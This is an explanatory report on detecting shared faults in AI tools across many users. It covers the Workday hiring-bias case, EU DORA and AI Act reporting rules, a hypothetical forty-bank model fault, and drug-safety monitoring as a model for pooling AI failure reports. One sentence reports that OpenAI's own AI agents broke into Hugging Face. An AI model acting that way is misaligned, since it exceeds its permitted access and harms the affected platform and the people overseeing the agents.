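Job applicants usually don't know whether an AI scored them or how other applicants fared. Suing together lets them share costs and lawyers, but progress can still be slow. In January 2026, lawyers for the applicants in the AI bias suit against Workday were disputing the judge's accusation of unreasonable delays and seeking help from other firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

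An employer can compare its own applicants' scores with its decisions and can turn a feature off, but it cannot see whether other employers also rejected the people it rejected.

Workday is in the best position to find out, because it hosts the applicants' data and can see which customers have turned on AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also look up the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. If it found a fault, it could change the tool for everyone. But its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential personal data except under a court order.

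That exception has not been enough to get the data to the applicants' lawyers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the applicants had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain it on demand. The applicants' lawyers had asked customers for the data, and some had told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution together. By November, the data the applicants had obtained still contained no ages, according to Bot Mutiny, and their expert had not analysed age.

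Beeler also let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests. The results were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice. Workday did not waive that privilege by publishing a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias. Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that other companies put lawyers in charge of their bias tests to keep the results privileged. The advice is sensible, but if vendors follow it, employers may never see the most useful evidence about the tools they share.

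Beeler did order Workday to produce the reports it files with the government on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. These reports may show what Workday knew about differences between groups, but they cannot show what happened to an applicant at several other employers.

The lawsuit is about whether the tools disadvantage protected groups, such as people over 40, so even with complete data it would not measure outcome homogenisation. A tool might misread a particular résumé layout and reject everyone who uses that layout, whatever their age, race, sex or disability. Those applicants could be rejected for every job they apply for without having a discrimination claim.

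A regulator could look for this more directly. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, backed Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). But supporting a lawsuit does not let the agency see across employers. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* notes that researchers have rarely studied how errors coincide when several firms use the same algorithm.

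Bommasani and colleagues point out that tracking real applicants across employers would raise privacy problems. But measuring the overlap in rejections requires only a tool's inputs and outputs. A regulator could therefore write 1,000 fictional applications, have experienced recruiters confirm that the applicants suit the jobs, run the applications through each employer's version of the tool, and count the rejections that employers have in common.

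## European rules that give one authority a view across users

European financial supervisors can already compare records from thousands of customers of the same supplier, which no employer in the Workday case could do. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to tell supervisors which technology suppliers they use and to report major technology failures. The EU AI Act adds reporting duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most capable models, although lawmakers have postponed many of these duties. Under both laws, authorities learn much more about large failures than about small ones that many firms share.

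### The register of suppliers

Under DORA, every firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services. Once a year it sends the register to its national supervisor, which passes it to the European authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets (AFM's *Register of Information*). The register records the type of service, the business function it supports and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

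Subcontractors appear only if they underpin a service that supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The firm numbers each link in the chain, so its direct supplier is 1, that supplier's subcontractor is 2, and so on.

A bank's register shows which cloud company it depends on, and combining all the registers shows how many others depend on the same company. The European authorities started from this combined data when they chose which suppliers to designate as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They also consider a supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in essential activities and whether firms could use another supplier.

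In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. The overseer can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations. It can examine how the supplier reports incidents, manages subcontractors and protects its systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). A supplier that withholds information risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

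The recommendations are not binding. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This power is strong but poorly targeted if the fault affects only one model among hundreds of cloud services.

The overseers also have only about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two for each designated company, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, add that regulators could have limited control over US cloud providers even though some of their EU subsidiaries are on the list.

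### Whether a model shows up

Whether the register reveals a general-purpose model depends on how the bank buys it. A bank that has a contract with OpenAI lists OpenAI, but a bank that uses the same model through Microsoft's cloud lists Microsoft, and adds OpenAI only if it treats OpenAI as a subcontractor for a critical or important function. The bank might reasonably decide that OpenAI is not such a subcontractor, because Microsoft runs the model on its own servers and OpenAI never sees the bank's prompts.

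Like the US inventory of AI uses, the register has no dedicated field for the model or its version. Its standard list of service types includes cloud platforms and software but not AI models. A supervisor who searched for Amazon would find firms that run a model on Bedrock mixed with firms that only use Amazon to store files.

In a statement on July 31, 2026, the three authorities called on firms to keep continuously updated inventories of their technology, including AI components, and to assess how those components depend on one another. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) notes that the statement puts no new legal duties on model developers, though it expects banks to ask them more about their models' limitations and how they fail. A good inventory would let a bank answer a supervisor's question within hours, but each bank keeps its own, so the supervisor has to know what to ask.

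Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Research the European Central Bank (ECB) published in November 2026 found that banks relying on the same technology could face shared risks even if they use it for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

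Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 19 critical suppliers. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the three authorities' joint oversight work under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). DORA lets suppliers volunteer, but the officials gave no timetable. If a developer joined, its overseer could ask it for a list of model updates and known faults without going through a cloud company.

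### What DORA's incident reports reveal

A firm must also report every major technology incident to its supervisor. It must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and a final report giving the cause within another month. The national supervisor passes the details to the European authorities and the ECB.

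Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, about one for every five or six firms, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Suppliers and other outside parties caused 29% of these incidents. The count excludes the roughly 15% of notified incidents that had no final report by early February 2026.

The reports work well for large shared failures. On February 27, 2025, a storage fault stopped the euro area's main settlement system for about ten hours, and the number of reports rose visibly that month. The outage disrupted each affected firm enough for that firm to report it independently, and supervisors could then see that the incidents were connected.

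A faulty model would be harder to recognise because firms choose the cause from five broad categories: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external event. A bank could plausibly put a bad model update under either system failure or external event. The authorities plan to link incident reports to the registers, which would help them count incidents by supplier. They could then calculate a rough incident rate per firm with a contract, but not per use of the service.

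### Who tells whom under the AI Act

The AI Act calls the organisation that uses an AI system the deployer, and the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name the provider. For high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, the Act sets out a chain of reports:

1. The deployer monitors the system and passes relevant findings to the provider. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and tell both the provider and the national authority.
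2. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it immediately tells the provider, then the authority.
3. The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers.
4. The provider reports serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
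5. The national authority notifies the European Commission.

An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, some reports go first to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. This applies when the same company or corporate group supplies both the model and the high-risk system built on it. A system that OpenAI built on its own model would generally fall under the AI Office, while one that Microsoft built on the same model would fall under a national authority. The AI Office must pass what it learns to the authority where the provider is based. Financial supervisors generally remain responsible for systems that banks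 provide themselves.

Very little of this chain operates yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties by more than a year:

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deployers and providers of high-risk systems for uses such as credit, hiring and education | Starts December 2, 2027 |
| Deployers and providers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Starts August 2, 2028 |
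| Developers of the most capable models: assess risks and report serious incidents | In force since August 2, 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2026 |

The provider's duties to monitor and to report incidents probably have little practical effect before December 2027. They are in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone in the same way, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. Systems already on the market by the relevant date can also stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new version of the underlying model would count as such a change.

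### What developers of the most capable models must report

The duties already in force apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

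The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They commit to monitoring their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums. They also agree to give some independent evaluators access to their models. To find serious incidents, they look at sources such as news reports and incident databases, and make it easier for companies that build on the model to report problems.

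Signatories send a first report within two days of learning that a model may have been involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

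The AI Office could therefore learn of a serious fault from a developer even if no hospital or bank reported it. But most monitoring under the Code focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These categories do not cover faults such as misreading pay slips.

The early cases have been dramatic. In August 2026 the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs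 as the Act's first enforcement test.

### A small fault at forty banks

Suppose forty banks in six countries use the same general-purpose model through one cloud company. Each bank lends in only one country. The model reads loan applicants' pay slips and estimates how much they can afford to repay. After an update, it leaves out overtime pay in 1.5% of applications. The fault lasts three weeks, until the next update happens to remove it.

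In that time each bank handles 4,000 applications. The model understates the income of 60 applicants, and the bank wrongly refuses loans to 20 of them. Extra work and lost business cost each bank €6,000. Thirty of the banks receive one complaint each.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a major incident must affect a critical service, which bank lending probably is, and must normally meet at least two of six thresholds. A malicious break-in that could lead to data losses needs to meet only one threshold.

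| Threshold | What meets it | Each bank | All forty together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | For example, over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000 clients | 60 clients (1.5%) | 2,400 clients (1.5%) |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over two hours' downtime for a critical service | Three weeks: met | Three weeks: met |
| Geography | Impact in two or more EU countries | One country | Six countries: met |
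| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients | One complaint at most | 30 complaints: met |
| Data losses | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or compliance | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| Cost | Over €100,000 | €6,000 | €240,000: met |

Each bank meets one threshold and does not have to report, although a single bank with the same total business would meet four. The rules combine repeated small incidents that have the same apparent cause, but only within one firm. A supplier may sometimes send one report for all its affected customers, but only about a major incident.

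The geography threshold nearly solves the problem. A bank must consider whether a supplier's fault may affect firms in other countries, "to the extent such information is available". A bank that knew about the other 39 might therefore meet a second threshold and have to report the fault. Without that knowledge, it meets only one threshold and has no such duty. Media coverage meets the reputation threshold, so a newspaper story about the fault could also trigger the duty. Supervisors might then receive forty reports at once, but only after the fault had become public.

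Some banks might never reach the thresholds. DORA defines a technology incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A bank could easily treat a drop in a model's accuracy as a lending problem. If it classified the error as a technology incident, it would have to keep a record in its own log, which its supervisor could ask to see. The evidence might then be spread across forty banks' logs, which nobody would have a reason to compare.

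The cloud company would probably have the first chance to spot the pattern. If a dozen banks contacted its help desk about missing overtime, it could tell the model's developer and perhaps return all forty banks to the older version. Under DORA, contracts for critical functions must require suppliers to report developments that could materially affect the service, but the company might decide that a 1.5% error rate in one customer's tool did not qualify. Its lead overseer could demand the help desk records, but would need some reason to look.

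The AI Act would not fill the gap in December 2026, because its high-risk duties for uses such as credit assessment start a year later, according to the National Law Review. The model's developer already has to report serious incidents, but 800 wrongly refused loans would probably not count as one.

After December 2027, if one software company had sold the lending tool to all forty banks, it would have to gather and analyse data on the tool's performance, and could notice 2,400 similar errors. If each bank had built its own tool on the general-purpose model, each would be the provider of a separate system. The Act would then require forty monitoring plans, each for a system with 60 errors, and no provider would have to combine the results. Banks can also meet their monitoring duty as deployers by following financial rules on internal governance, so their findings may stay inside the bank.

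If the model had left out maternity pay instead of overtime, the same number of errors could have counted as a serious incident, because most of the people refused would have been women and the refusals might have broken discrimination law. A bank would still have to notice what the refused applicants had in common, and it could easily attribute 20 refusals in three weeks to ordinary lending decisions.

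### The cost of reporting

Banks objected to DORA's reporting rules before they took effect. Many respondents to a public consultation found the method for classifying incidents too complex and said reporting made incidents harder to manage, according to a document published by the Council of the EU. The first notice can fall due while engineers are still trying to restore the service.

The registers also take work. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*, the European Banking Authority added another check on the quality of their contents in 2026, with a possible resubmission in April. Goodwin advises technology suppliers to insist that banks keep their contractual demands proportionate to the risk.

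Supervisors reply that they need the information to see dependencies that no single bank can see. An article on ECB supervision in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) says DORA has given supervisors "a better handle" on banks' reliance on outside suppliers. The European Supervisory Authorities say common reporting rules make them aware of risks sooner. The same report shows that reporting effort can be wasted, since some firms had typed dates into a field meant for sums of money.

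The Commission set the thresholds partly to spare smaller firms, and there is a good case for limiting full reports to major incidents. If all forty banks had to file the usual three reports on the overtime fault, supervisors would receive 120 reports about a loss of €240,000. A short notice giving the supplier, the service, the date and the kind of error would take each bank much less work, and forty of them would be enough for supervisors to see the pattern.

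Lawmakers gave similar reasons for softening the AI Act, saying that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected. They also dropped a planned binding template for how providers set out their monitoring. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisations. That should save providers some paperwork, but if each one counts errors differently, an authority will find it harder to combine the results.

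## How drug safety monitoring pools reports

In drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, a doctor can report a single suspected harm from a medicine without proving that the medicine caused it, whereas a European bank has to report a technology fault only when it is large. Drug regulators combine doctors' reports to find harms that no doctor or hospital could recognise alone. They check their findings against health records and further studies, and can then restrict the medicine or stop its sale.

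### Why trials miss rare harms

Drug companies test new medicines in clinical trials before regulators approve them. These trials are too small to detect very rare reactions, often exclude vulnerable patients and may end before slow-developing harms appear (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*).

Suppose a new arthritis drug causes serious liver inflammation in one patient in 10,000. If a trial gives the drug to 3,000 people, there is a 74% chance that none of them will develop the condition. By the rule of three, that result would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. For a 95% chance of at least one case, the trial would need 30,000 people on the drug, and investigators could easily attribute a single case to chance. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will develop the condition,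 but most of their doctors will see only one case.

About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that pre-approval trials did not detect, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a 2026 study of UK health records.

### From one doctor to VigiBase

A doctor in Spain who sees one of these patients can send a report to the national regulator. This spontaneous reporting is largely voluntary and depends on someone suspecting the drug. Patients and drug companies also send reports. As *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* describes, a report can include the patient's age and sex, the reaction, its dates and its outcome. It also lists the patient's drugs and marks each as suspected, interacting with another drug, or taken at the same time.

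The reports use standard codes for reactions and drugs, so analysts can count cases together even if doctors described them in different words or languages. The Spanish report then enters EudraVigilance, the EU's database. Since 2017 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has regularly passed such reports to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. The centre runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026.

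In the United States, reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, covering products from drugs to animal food. In March 2026, it began moving these databases into one system that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

Who files reports differs between countries. Excluding COVID-19 vaccines, consumers file 53% of the reports in FDA's drug database, while physicians file 71% of those in Japan's (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). A difference between two countries' reports may therefore reflect who files them rather than how the drug affects patients.

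### Looking for disproportionate reports

The reports do not show how many people took each drug, so analysts cannot calculate how often a harm occurs. They can still check whether the harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Suppose a small database contains these reports:

| | Liver inflammation | Other reactions | All reports | Share with liver inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
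| New arthritis drug | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| All other drugs | 30 | 1,470 | 1,500 | 2% |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = (20/200) ÷ (30/1,500) = 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5

Evans, Waller and Davis developed this measure using Britain's Yellow Card reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). For a signal, they required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the drug made no difference. Liver inflammation accounts for 50 of the 1,700 reports in the table, so one would expect about six cases among the new drug's 200 reports. The actual 20 cases give a chi-squared value of about 40, well above the minimum.

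A chi-squared value of 4 is only slightly stricter than the usual 5% significance level, so a database with thousands of drugs and reactions will produce many signals by chance. EMA describes another rule, which requires at least three reports and a PRR whose 95% confidence interval is entirely above 1. In the example, that interval runs from about 2.9 to 8.6.

Evans and his co-authors tried their rule on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The screening reduced a large database to a list experts could work through, but they still had to read the cases.

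A PRR of 5 describes the reports and does not show that the drug makes liver inflammation five times as likely. The patients might have had a virus or taken another drug that harms the liver. The 200 reports could also have come from 2,000 users or 2 million, and the PRR would be the same. EMA calls such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting".

The ratio can also fall even when the risk has not changed. If a news story prompted 800 extra reports of headaches from the new drug, liver inflammation would make up 20 of 1,000 reports, or 2%. The PRR would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear.

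### Missing and duplicate reports

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. If nine-tenths of the reports in the table were missing at random, two of the drug's remaining 20 reports and three of the other drugs' remaining 150 would mention liver inflammation. The PRR would still be 5, but two cases are too few to meet the rule.

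Some harms are more likely to be reported than others, however. The FDA's archived data guide, *Adverse Event Reporting System*, notes that publicity and how long a drug has been on sale can affect whether someone reports a harm. Doctors are also less likely to suspect a drug when the harm is common anyway, such as a heart attack in an older patient.

Duplicates create the opposite problem, because one illness could meet the three-case minimum if a doctor, a patient and a drug company all report it. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed likely duplicates, which reduced VigiBase from 42.4 million reports to 39.5 million and FDA's drug database from 26.3 million to 20.3 million. The Uppsala centre's own screening was more cautious and, as of December 2022, had marked 667,322 of 33.2 million VigiBase reports (2%) as suspected duplicates, according to *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the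 atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*. The two methods used different criteria, so the true share is uncertain.

About 11 million reports appear in both VigiBase and the FDA's database. An analyst who finds the same pattern in both may be counting many of the same patients twice.

Barrett and colleagues at the Uppsala centre built a new method for finding duplicates, which gives each pair of reports a score. Two reports that share a rare drug score higher than two that share paracetamol, and matching dates also raise the score. A doctor checked 100 pairs of drug reports that the method had flagged and judged 54 to be true duplicates, compared with 41 of 100 for the older method. On lists of known duplicate drug reports from several countries, the new method found between 40% and 86% of them.

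Removing too many reports as duplicates can also hide a harm. In one African country, the older method would have cut 19,042 reports to 13,363, and the new one to 18,756. When a doctor checked 15 of the pairs the older method had flagged there, none were duplicates. The older method judged how rare a drug or reaction was from worldwide figures, so ordinary reports from a country with different medicines could look like duplicates.

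Privacy protections make duplicates harder to find. VigiBase no longer holds patients' initials, and national centres often leave details out of the anonymised reports they share. Even a person reading two VigiBase reports cannot always tell whether they describe the same patient.

### Searching health records through Sentinel

Spontaneous reporting misses a harm when nobody suspects the drug caused it. Active surveillance avoids this problem by searching records that insurers and hospitals already keep. In 2007, the US Congress ordered FDA to build such a system, and FDA built Sentinel, which relies mainly on insurance claims.

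The records stay with the organisations that hold them, which Sentinel calls data partners. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* describes how a study works:

1. Each data partner converts its records into a common format.
2. FDA designs a study, and the Sentinel Operations Center turns it into a computer program.
3. Every partner taking part runs that program on its own records.
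4. The partners send back results that do not identify patients.
5. The centre combines the results, and FDA interprets them.

In the liver example, FDA could compare people taking the new arthritis drug with people taking an older one. A person-year is one person followed for one year, or two people followed for six months each. Three insurers might return these totals:

| Insurer | New drug: cases | New drug: person-years | Older drug: cases | Older drug: person-years |
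|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10,000 | 6 | 20,000 |
| B | 4 | 5,000 | 5 | 15,000 |
| C | 14 | 25,000 | 13 | 45,000 |
| Total | 24 | 40,000 | 24 | 80,000 |

The new drug's users have six cases per 10,000 person-years and the older drug's users have three. No single insurer has enough cases to show a statistically significant difference, but the three together do. Unlike the PRR, this comparison divides cases by person-years, so it gives a rate. A real study would have to adjust for differences between the two groups, such as age and illness.

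The Sentinel Initiative reports that its network covers 138.7 million people whose records are still growing. The network has 541.5 million patient identifiers, more than the population of the United States, partly because people who change insurers may get a new identifier.

A single case can prompt a study. FDA staff found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low on nadolol, one of the heart drugs known as beta-blockers. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) explains that FDA then used Sentinel to find out how many children took these drugs and how often they had low blood sugar. Together with evidence from other sources, the results led to a new warning for all beta-blockers.

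In other cases, Sentinel has weakened a suspicion. A small registry of pregnant women who had taken the sleep disorder drugs modafinil or armodafinil suggested a higher rate of heart defects in their babies, but two Sentinel studies found no such link.

FDA also searches Sentinel without a particular harm in mind. When it did this for semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, the alerts included nausea, which is a known side effect, and obesity, which was probably why some patients were taking the drug. By the end of 2024, only two alerts from these searches had prompted a formal look at a new safety signal, and FDA closed both at an early stage.

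Insurance claims often lack clinical detail, such as how severe an illness was. Between 2022 and 2024, FDA decided that Sentinel's main system could not adequately answer 134 safety questions, most of which reviewers had raised before approving a drug. FDA has been adding hospital and clinic records to fill some of the gaps.

The next version of Sentinel may also give up some local control. In *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), a notice to possible contractors, FDA said it was considering having a data broker acquire and license health data. A separate contract would cover a government-owned platform used as a data repository.

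### Correcting for repeated looks

Repeating a query as new records arrive could catch a harm earlier, but each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. If a drug is safe, one test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests on the growing data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. It would be 40% if each test used a separate set of data, but it is lower here because each test includes the data from all the earlier ones.

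Analysts correct for this by setting a stricter threshold before they begin. With ten looks, requiring significance at about the 1% level each time brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%. A real harm then needs stronger evidence to trigger the alarm, so the warning may come later. Analysts can also make the threshold very strict at first and relax it as data accumulate. This makes early false alarms rarer and leaves the final test almost as sensitive as a single look, but it is slower to catch a large harm at the start.

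*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested sequential methods of this kind on past data from nine US health plans. Sentinel has since built repeated analyses into its standard tools and demonstrated them on COVID-19 treatments.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis. Merck promoted it as safer than older painkillers, which can damage the stomach. More than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Reports, trials and health records all contributed evidence, but at different times:

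| Date | Source | What it showed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | VIGOR, a trial in 8,076 patients | More heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older painkiller |
| February 2001 | FDA | Two reports on possible heart and circulation problems |
| April 2002 | FDA | Told Merck to add precautions to the drug's label |
| Late 2003 | VigiBase | First report of a heart attack naming rofecoxib as a suspect |
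| September 2004 | APPROVe, a trial on preventing bowel polyps | 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients |
| Late 2004 | VigiBase | Heart attack reports passed a statistical threshold |
| February 2005 | Records from Kaiser Permanente, a US health system | Higher risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death at high doses |

VIGOR gave the first strong warning, with heart attacks about five times as common on rofecoxib as on naproxen, but the result was open to two interpretations. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that the trial had no placebo group and that its investigators suggested naproxen might have protected patients' hearts. If rofecoxib had been harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, a remarkably large effect for a painkiller.

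Researchers called for more safety trials after VIGOR, but the FDA did not ask Merck for them, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. *Failing the Public Health* (2004) describes the 2002 label change as the only significant action the FDA took. The FDA also helped fund the study of Kaiser's records, published as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). APPROVe largely settled whether rofecoxib raised cardiovascular risk, because it compared the drug with a placebo in patients who had no known heart disease.

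VigiBase was even later than the label. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* traced VigiBase's reports by the date they entered the database. The first heart attack report arrived more than a year after FDA had asked for precautions. The statistical score, a cautious estimate of how far reports exceeded the expected number, passed its threshold of 2 only after Merck had withdrawn the drug. National regulators may have received some of the reports before VigiBase recorded them.

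The delay probably arose mainly because heart attacks are common. A doctor with 50 patients like those in APPROVe would have seen, on average, less than one extra heart attack or stroke during the trial, and could easily have blamed any extra case on age. Spontaneous reports are better at revealing rare and distinctive harms, such as liver failure in a healthy young person. To detect a moderate rise in a common illness, researchers usually need a comparison group, which both trials and health records can provide.

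After the withdrawal, new heart attack reports in VigiBase jumped in the third quarter of 2006 and again in the second quarter of 2008. The statistical score rose from 2.9 in late 2004 to more than 48. Publicity and lawsuits are more likely explanations than an increase in the drug's danger, because Merck was no longer selling rofecoxib. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that particular events strongly affected how many rofecoxib reports FDA received. Anyone who judged the drug's risk by the number of reports would have wrongly concluded that it rose steeply after people stopped taking it.

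VigiBase eventually received 2,422 reports of heart attacks with rofecoxib as a suspect. *Failing the Public Health* suggests that the drug might have caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, many times the number of reports. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests as many as 1.3 million worldwide, which is the extra risk in the APPROVe trial, 16 per 1,000, multiplied by 80 million users. That is probably much too high, because it assumes that everyone faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, who took the drug for far longer than many ordinary users.

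### What regulators can do about a signal

The Uppsala centre can alert countries to a signal, but it cannot order a company to change a label or stop selling a drug. National regulators have that power. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists potential signals each quarter. After evaluating a signal, FDA can respond in several ways:

| Response | Effect | Example |
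|---|---|---|
| No new action | Routine monitoring continues | FDA judged the existing infection warning for ustekinumab, a Crohn's disease drug, to be adequate |
| Label change | Doctors and patients learn of the risk | Low blood sugar in children taking beta-blockers |
| Risk management programme | Patients can get the drug only with certain precautions | Blood tests for people taking clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, until 2025 |
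| Required study or trial | The company must investigate the risk | Possible when reports and Sentinel cannot answer the question |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Sales stop | Rofecoxib, although Merck withdrew it voluntarily |

By law, FDA can make a company do more research only after finding that existing reports and Sentinel's main system are not sufficient. To require a clinical trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments, FDA must also find that a less demanding study would not be enough. These rules keep companies from duplicating work that FDA can do itself, and patients from joining unnecessary trials.

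Most checks do not lead to a restriction. Between 2022 and 2024, the Sentinel Operations Center counted 17 studies after which the FDA decided no action was needed. It also counted four label changes and one withdrawal that Sentinel had contributed to.

FDA can also relax a restriction when later evidence supports it. The maker of alosetron, a drug for severe irritable bowel syndrome, withdrew it in 2000, soon after its approval, following reports of bowel damage. FDA allowed it back in 2002 with a programme to manage the risk, and loosened the requirements in 2016. Sentinel data then showed that the rate of bowel damage between 2016 and 2020 was consistent with the rate already on the label, and FDA ended the programme.

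## Proposals to pool reports of AI failures

Several researchers want a reporting system for AI like the one for drugs, and US hospitals can already report AI failures to a shared registry. The proposals differ over who should report, who should receive the reports and what the recipient could do about them.

### Who would report what, and to whom

Peter Embí, a doctor who studies health data, coined the word "algorithmovigilance" in a 2021 commentary to mean evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. According to Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), Embí argued that an algorithm's performance changes with new data, settings and users, so hospitals must keep checking it. He was arguing for monitoring more than designing a reporting system. Three years later, Embí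 (2024) told a federal advisory committee that monitoring needed new systems and approaches.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system for reporting AI failures could work. Patients, clinicians, hospitals, researchers and developers could all report a suspected harm. Each report would describe the AI system's version, its hardware and software, how it processed the data, and what happened before the error. Reports without sensitive data could go on GitHub, a site where programmers track software faults, and the rest into a private database. Each AI system would come with a document, much like a drug leaflet, listing its known faults and how often they occur. The proposal leaves open who would have to act on the reports. Requiring so many details could also discourage reporting, since a nurse who finds the wrong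 drug in a note is unlikely to know what hardware the system runs on.

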